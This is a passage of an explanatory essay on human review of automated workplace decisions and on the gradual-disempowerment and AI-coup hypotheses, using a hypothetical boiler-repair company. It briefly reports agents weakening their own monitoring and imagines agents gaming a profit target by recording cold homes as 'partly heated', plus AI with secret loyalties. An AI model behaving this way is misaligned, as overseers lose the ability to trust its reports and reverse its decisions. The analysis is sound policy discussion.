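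Proper review is expensive. If each of the 500 cases took 20 minutes, the firm would need 21 reviewers, and at £30 an hour the daily cost would rise from £240 to £5,000. Employers also object that review delays action when a passenger has reported an assault and the driver is still on the road. Keeping a qualified person on duty all night is a burden for a small platform.

But most of the 500 proposals are likely to be minor, such as shift swaps. If ten are suspensions or dismissals, the supervisor can spend 20 minutes on each and 30 seconds on each of the other 490, and finish in 7 hours and 25 minutes. The firm should sort the cases by what happens to the worker, not by the software's confidence, since otherwise the software would determine which of its own decisions get a proper check.

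Uber's own figures suggest that human review is manageable for the most serious decisions. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Spending half an hour on each would take one person 63 hours, less than two weeks' work. Suspensions for suspected fraud may be far more common, and Uber says they were usually brief.

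### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

A reviewer with enough time may still fail to disagree with the software when she should. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one racial group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. This was an online experiment, and professional recruiters might resist more.

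Training doesn't solve the problem of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. Half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who saw only correct advice. The AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias may therefore achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also argues that the law neglects causes such as poor design and working conditions, and that an awareness requirement is hard to enforce.

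People do sometimes catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They could compare the score with other information about each family, including what the caller had said.

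Managers often lack such a basis for comparison, and some of those in the OECD survey couldn't easily follow their software's logic. A supervisor who can't tell why the courier's score rose doesn't know what to ask him.

Even a diligent reviewer can make decisions worse on average. Let e be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors she corrects, and w the share of correct decisions she wrongly reverses. Her review reduces the number of mistakes only if

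e·c > (1 − e)·w

Suppose the software gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong and a human reviewer corrects half of them. If she also reverses 3% of the 950 correct decisions, she removes 25 mistakes and adds about 28. She reduces the total number of mistakes only if she reverses less than about 2.6% of the correct decisions. If the software improves until only 1% of its decisions are wrong, and she still corrects half of those, the limit falls to about 0.5%.

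This is the best objection to human review, and it agrees with the earlier finding that managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test made worse hires. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, also found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination did better when people alone were more accurate than the AI alone.

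However, counting mistakes treats them all as equal. Wrongly closing an honest courier's account takes away his living, while letting a dishonest one keep working may lose the platform a few meals. A firm can reasonably accept several undeserved reprieves to prevent one wrongful dismissal. It could also let reviewers cancel the software's penalties but not add new ones.

### What a reviewer needs

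The court rulings and experiments both suggest that a reviewer needs enough time to look into a case, the authority to refuse without asking permission, and some information that didn't come from the software, which usually means hearing from the worker. The Platform Work Directive bars platforms from dismissing or punishing overseers for doing their job, a protection many laws lack.

Consequences for error are harder to get right. A reviewer who approves a wrong dismissal can blame the software, but one who reinstates a thief has to justify the decision, so approving is safer. A firm could change this by checking a sample of approvals as carefully as it checks reversals. It could also include a few invented cases with known errors, much as airport scanners insert fake images of weapons to test staff. This would show within weeks whether reviewers are reading the files.

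Regulators could use the same method. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are cheap but may miss ineffective oversight, with trials, which cost far more. A checklist would confirm that the supervisor with 58 seconds per case is in place, is trained and can press a button, while a trial would show how many wrong dismissals she stops.

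If she stops none, her main function may be to take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names this role after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Post Office's sub-postmasters were in the same position. The supervisor didn't choose the software, its threshold or her caseload, but her name is on the dismissal. Article 22 may even give firms a reason to create such a post, since a signature that is accepted as human involvement takes the decision outside the ban. Making her personally liable would give her a reason to be careful, as liability seems to have done for auditors, but it would be unfair unless she could also refuse the caseload.

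In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they often legitimise faulty systems because people can't provide the oversight expected of them. Green would put the burden on the institution. It would have to justify and evaluate its system and then get democratic approval for it, according to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post that supports the idea.

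A works council is a rough equivalent of voters in a company. A German employer that has one must consult it before every dismissal, or the dismissal is invalid. Its members know the workplace, and the law protects them from dismissal, so they can object more freely than a supervisor whose boss bought the software. They would also probably hear about the ambulance. But the council usually can't veto a dismissal, and if the courier is self-employed, he has no council.

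## Could this add up to a loss of human control over the economy?

A reviewer can correct a single decision by reinstating a courier, but some researchers worry that people could lose the ability to correct the companies and governments that make such decisions. Under the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over institutions step by step as AI replaces their participation, without a sudden takeover. The hypothesis predicts the effects of AI that is more capable and more widely used than today's, and it rests on several claims, any of which could be wrong.

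### The argument, step by step

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the argument to the economy, culture and the state. For companies and governments it goes like this:

1. Companies and governments serve people partly because people make them, by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. Perhaps more importantly, they need people to work, buy, pay taxes and obey the law.
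2. AI that does most jobs better or more cheaply removes much of that need.
3. Firms that hand over more decisions to AI outcompete firms that insist on close human oversight. Governments face similar pressure from rival states.
4. What companies and governments do then drifts away from what people want. Nobody has to plan this, and every AI system may do exactly what its owner asked.
5. Drift in one institution speeds it up in others, for example when companies that profit from automation lobby against limits on it.
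6. Eventually people may have too little money, knowledge or organisation to reverse the change.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for work has made up around 60% for over a century. A supermarket chain therefore needs people both to stack the shelves and to buy the food. If AI did most of the work, people would need another source of income to remain customers worth serving.

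Governments could provide that income, but Kulveit and colleagues think this would shift the problem instead of solving it. States that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and often give them less say as a result. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same, while its citizens depended on it for their income. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the effect depends a lot on the institutions a country already has.

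People might not notice the loss, because it could happen during a boom. If the economy grew tenfold while the share that people direct fell from 95% to 20%, people would still control about twice as many resources as before. Kulveit and colleagues call this falling share relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities.

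### What automating managers adds

A company could automate all its frontline work and still have people deciding what that work is for. Managers interpret the aims they receive and notice when the result is something nobody wanted.

Suppose a company repairs boilers in 3,000 homes a day, and its board asks for more profit per visit. If robots did the repairs but a human manager still planned the work, she would decide what the request meant, perhaps shorter journeys and fewer repeat visits. She would know without being told not to leave an elderly couple without heating in January because they had a cheap contract. If software also planned the work, it could turn the board's request into a schedule without anyone considering the couple.

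A capable model may have the information that old people need heating. Whether it uses that information depends on its training and on the target the company has set, and the people who decide these things may never hear from the couple. An angry customer used to be able to reach the manager who corrected the target.

Losing that manager may make the next delegation easier. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a cycle in which institutions treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and delegate more, and people then lose the skills they would need to challenge the result. The paper is about governments, but a company could enter the same cycle. The company could also break the cycle by paying for practice, as airlines do with simulator training for pilots who mostly fly on autopilot.

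### A few people in control, or nobody

People often use "losing control to AI" to mean either of two outcomes. In one, a few people control much more than anyone does now. In the other, no person is effectively in control.

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could concentrate power. Someone who wants to seize a country has always needed soldiers and officials, many of whom might refuse to help. AI could remove this obstacle if a leader had an AI workforce loyal only to him, if somebody built secret loyalties into systems that others trusted, or if a small group had sole access to the most powerful models. Something similar could happen on a smaller scale in a company, where a chief executive whose agents took orders only from him would not need the accountants' cooperation.

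This works only if AI is obedient, but gradual disempowerment can happen even then, because it comes from the combined effect of many instructions. A landlord, a bank and a builder could each get exactly what they asked of their software, and together produce a town where few people can afford to live.

The remedies therefore differ. Making AI follow its owner's instructions more faithfully reduces the risk that nobody is in control, but would also make it easier for a chief executive to act alone. Requiring agreement from several people with different interests would reduce both risks.

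A person's attempt to seize power using AI could also lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum that discusses AI risk, pointed out that such a person has to trust the AI with that power and can't easily use other people to check it, since he is trying to do without them. If the AI's aims turn out to differ from his, he may have helped it to take over.

Ownership is the main reason to expect concentration first. If pay for work fell from 60% of national income to 20%, the other 80% would go to owners of land, buildings, computers and companies. These owners are people, so most people would lose influence while a minority gained it. Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, presents a tail risk (an unlikely but very bad outcome) in which human-level AI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions.

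Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would keep even that minority in control, because markets might move too fast for owners to follow and some AI systems might effectively own themselves. They also cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who kept their land during the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is good evidence that owning the assets of an older economy does not guarantee power, but it is not a precedent for a world in which no person is in charge, because the entrepreneurs were people too.

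### Who can still refuse

Several groups have power over a company that does not depend on its middle managers:

| Who | What they can do | What could weaken this |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Replace the directors or sell their shares | A founder may hold most of the votes |
| Board | Dismiss the chief executive or cancel a project | It may see only reports that software has written |
| Creditors | Refuse new loans, or demand repayment if the firm breaks the terms | A firm with plenty of cash does not need them |
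| Customers | Buy from someone else | Rivals may use the same software |
| Courts and regulators | Order a practice to stop, or fine the firm | Cases take years |
| Voters | Change the law | Firms can lobby or move abroad |

The powers in the table have worked against automated systems, including Robodebt and RealPage's software, but they took years. People who can refuse immediately are valuable because these powers are so slow.

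Automated management could also strengthen some of these powers. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued that managers of large American companies had escaped their shareholders' control because shareholders were too numerous and scattered to supervise them. Software that reads every invoice could alert a board if the chief executive is paying his brother's firm double the market price. It could also carry out the board's instructions without the losses that Williamson expected at each level of a hierarchy.

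A company run this way would follow its owners' wishes more closely than most companies do today. That is evidence against the claim that firms will drift away from all human aims, at least while the owners pay attention. But closer owner control does not help workers and customers whose interests conflict with the owners', and it moves the economy towards control by fewer people.

### Would slow adoption keep people in charge?

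The best-known case for optimism is the essay "AI as Normal Technology", which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They expect AI to change the world as electricity did, profoundly but over decades. They have restated and defended the case in a newsletter of the same name.

Their reasoning starts from the gap between what a model can do and how organisations use it. Somebody has to turn the model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and companies have to change their procedures and sometimes wait for new laws. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day.

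Each of these steps gives people a chance to decide how to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to spend more and more of their work controlling AI systems, which would make many of them managers of a kind. They think companies will want such control because an unreliable agent is bad for business. They wrote in September 2025 that keeping AI under control, even if its aims are not quite right, "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

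That last claim looks less certain now, after OpenAI's report of agents that weakened their own monitoring. Some people also accept the economic argument but not the rest. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, discuss the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees that the effects on jobs have been slow but fears that AI will soon be dangerous in ways its developers can't predict. They reply that governments should make society more resilient to misuse instead of restricting what companies may release. They concede that slow adoption doesn't protect against attackers, who don't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. It might not protect against a small group trying to seize power either, although the group would still need an army or a government that already relied on AI.

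Critics also dispute what follows from slow change. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it repeatedly makes itself better at AI research. Narayanan repeated this condition in a conference talk, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). In 2025 the two thought AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading companies, so the condition matters more now.

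Speed may not be the main disagreement, since Kulveit and colleagues don't assume a sudden jump in AI's abilities and their scenario could also take decades. Slow adoption helps only if people use the time. Air traffic control technology is slow to replace because so much depends on it, and an AI system that took ten years to install could be just as hard to remove.

Even in the optimistic version, people may have much less say in decisions. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan imagined chief executives deferring to AI on most of their big decisions. The post argues that nothing about this is normal. One reply suggests that executives could defer to many narrow tools, none of which would resemble a human mind. Whether executives keep control of the company depends on whether they could reject the advice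 and still run the business.

### Would people fight back?

In the most detailed critique of the hypothesis, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse. In the past, people who felt threatened by a technology organised against it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Skilled professionals may now be better placed to organise than the textile workers were.

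These examples suggest that people are unlikely to slide passively into disempowerment, but they are weaker evidence about who would win if people resisted. The machine breakers' direct impact was mostly short-lived. The writers won limits on AI largely because the studios couldn't make new programmes without them, a dependence that AI might remove. Their success shows that workers can bargain over AI, and suggests that they should do so while employers still need them.

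Kulveit and colleagues consider that people might revolt, but expect AI surveillance and AI-run security forces to make protest much less effective. Jedlička thinks they give conflict too little attention. He imagines a political divide between people whose living depends on AI companies and people who have lost work or independence to them. This conflict might end in sensible limits, or in a repressive government that uses AI to stay in power.

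He also expects countries to diverge, because the EU has a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States mostly leaves companies alone. Kulveit and colleagues expect this too, but worry that countries that hold back would lose economic influence to those that don't. For the same reason, they regard rules that require human oversight as a stopgap. The more money such a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it.

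Early choices can also last a long time, even when people made them and are able to change them. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies by making one track width the standard for new lines, yet the Great Western Railway kept using its own wider track until 1892. Jedlička uses railways to show that history can branch at a single decision, and they also show that a decision can outlast the people who made it.

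*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as a risk with many contributors and no single decisive event, so most of the work of managing it must happen after AI is in use. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are much less worried, also want to focus on that stage.

### One company in three stages

The boiler repair company shows how the power to reverse a bad policy could shrink even though nobody gives up the right to reverse it. Suppose its software pushes customers on cheap contracts back by five days. Of the 3,000 jobs it plans each day, 60 are for homes without any heating. All the figures are invented.

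**The software advises.** The company has 60 schedulers, who plan 50 jobs each. On average, each scheduler sees one home without heating in the delayed list every day and can move it back to the top that morning. The operations director can drop the rule for everybody by the next day at almost no cost.

Schedulers may still lose influence at this stage. Deferring to good advice is not in itself a loss of control, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI. It becomes one if, for example, the advice distorts people's picture of reality or leads them to value judgements that aren't really theirs. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes measuring the loss as what a person could have achieved without the adviser minus what she achieves with it, judged by her original goals.

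If a scheduler used to get 90 of every 100 urgent homes repaired the same day and now gets 94 repaired, the loss is −4, which is a gain. If she gradually comes to trust the software too much and the number falls to 85, the loss is 5, even though her goal has not changed. In the model, an outside limit on the influence of the adviser, here the software, also limits part of the loss. The company could set such a limit by having schedulers plan one day a week without the software.

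**The software decides and a person signs off.** The company keeps five schedulers, who each approve 600 jobs in an eight-hour day, or one every 48 seconds. A delayed repair looks like any other job on their screens, so the company learns about the delays from complaints. If it takes two weeks to connect the complaints and the software supplier needs three more days to change the rule, 1,020 homes will have waited in the cold. At £150 each, compensation comes to £153,000. The operations director can still reverse the policy, but needs the supplier's help.

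**Agents set targets for other agents.** A finance agent turns the board's request into a target for each part of the business. To meet these targets, a scheduling agent delays work on cheap contracts, a purchasing agent stops stocking parts for old boilers, and a staffing agent lets some contractors go. All three decisions contribute to the delay, so there is no single rule to cancel.

If the director is lucky, the agents will follow instructions well. She can then tell them that no home may go without heating for more than a day, and they can replan every job that afternoon. That would be faster than changing the minds of 60 schedulers. Parts and contractors would still take a few weeks to return.

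If the agents keep finding other ways to meet the profit target, such as recording a cold house as "partly heated", the board has to switch them off. The five schedulers can then plan only 250 jobs a day by hand. At £100 a job, the company initially loses £275,000 a day, or about £12.4 million in total if it takes 90 days to rebuild its staff at a steady pace.

| Stage | Who can reverse the policy | How long it takes | Cost |
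|---|---|---|---|
| Software advises | Any scheduler, or the director for everyone | A day | Almost nothing |
| Software decides, a person signs off | The director, with the supplier's help | 17 days | £153,000 |
| Agents direct agents and follow a new instruction | The director | Hours once she notices, then weeks for parts and staff | Restocking and rehiring |
| Agents direct agents and get round the instruction | The board, by switching them off | About three months | £12.4 million |

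The delays cost only £9,000 a day in compensation. Paying that for almost four years would cost the company less than switching the agents off. The board has kept all its formal powers, but using them has become so expensive that it probably won't. A regulator or a court could force it to, and customers could leave if a competitor offered better service.

The company could avoid this by keeping the other 55 schedulers as a reserve. At £30,000 each they would cost £1.65 million a year, which pays off only if the company expects a failure of this size at least once every seven or eight years. A competitor without a reserve would have lower costs in every year without a failure. This is the strongest part of the case that competition rewards giving up human control, but it depends on failures being rare and on the people in cold houses bearing most of the harm. Higher compensation or a law requiring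 a working reserve would change the calculation.

### Signs to watch

To measure whether companies are moving in this direction, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI and how much money AI spends without human supervision. Three other measures would test the argument more directly.

**Spending that no person could have refused.** Somebody can refuse a payment or contract only if they have the authority to stop it and see it in time. Suppose the boiler company commits £80 million a year. Agents commit £30 million of this on their own, and a manager approves another £20 million of their orders. An auditor slips 20 absurd orders into her queue, and she approves them all. Her £20 million then counts as spending that nobody could effectively refuse, which brings the share to 62.5%. Based on the company's records, it would be 37.5%.

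A high share isn't alarming in itself, since Walmart's systems were generating restocking orders in 1991. The trend and the kind of spending matter more. Ending a contract that someone relies on for a living is more serious than reordering soup. Researchers would also have to agree on definitions in advance to avoid repeating the confusion in surveys of algorithmic management.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and never having a realistic way to restore it. Under that definition, a company that delegates nearly everything but could take it back within a week has lost much less than one that would need three years.

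A company can find out by running a drill. It picks a working policy, orders the reverse, and records how long the change takes to reach customers. It can also run one site for a day without the software, as hospitals practise working on paper in case their computers fail. The drill doesn't measure the time before anyone notices a problem, which was most of the delay when the five schedulers were signing off. The company would have to estimate that time from past mistakes.

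**Dependence on one supplier.** If a company buys scheduling, purchasing and staffing software from three vendors but all three products run on the same AI model, one update can change them all. Two useful measures of this dependence are the share of decisions that rely on the largest model supplier and the time needed to switch to another. EU law already requires banks to plan how they would leave a supplier of critical technology. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their own essays, includes one from July 2026 by Narayanan and Akash Kapur on the risk that AI companies lock in their business customers, so this is a concern for optimists too.

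A company could report a rising share of spending without human approval and still be able to reverse its policies in a day. If most companies were in this position, Narayanan and Kapoor's view would look right, because people would be delegating without losing control. If the time needed to reverse policies grew along with the share of unapproved spending, Kulveit and colleagues' view would gain support. This combination would matter most at rival companies that relied on the same supplier, because their customers would have no better company to turn to and a regulator couldn't switch the software off at all of them at once.
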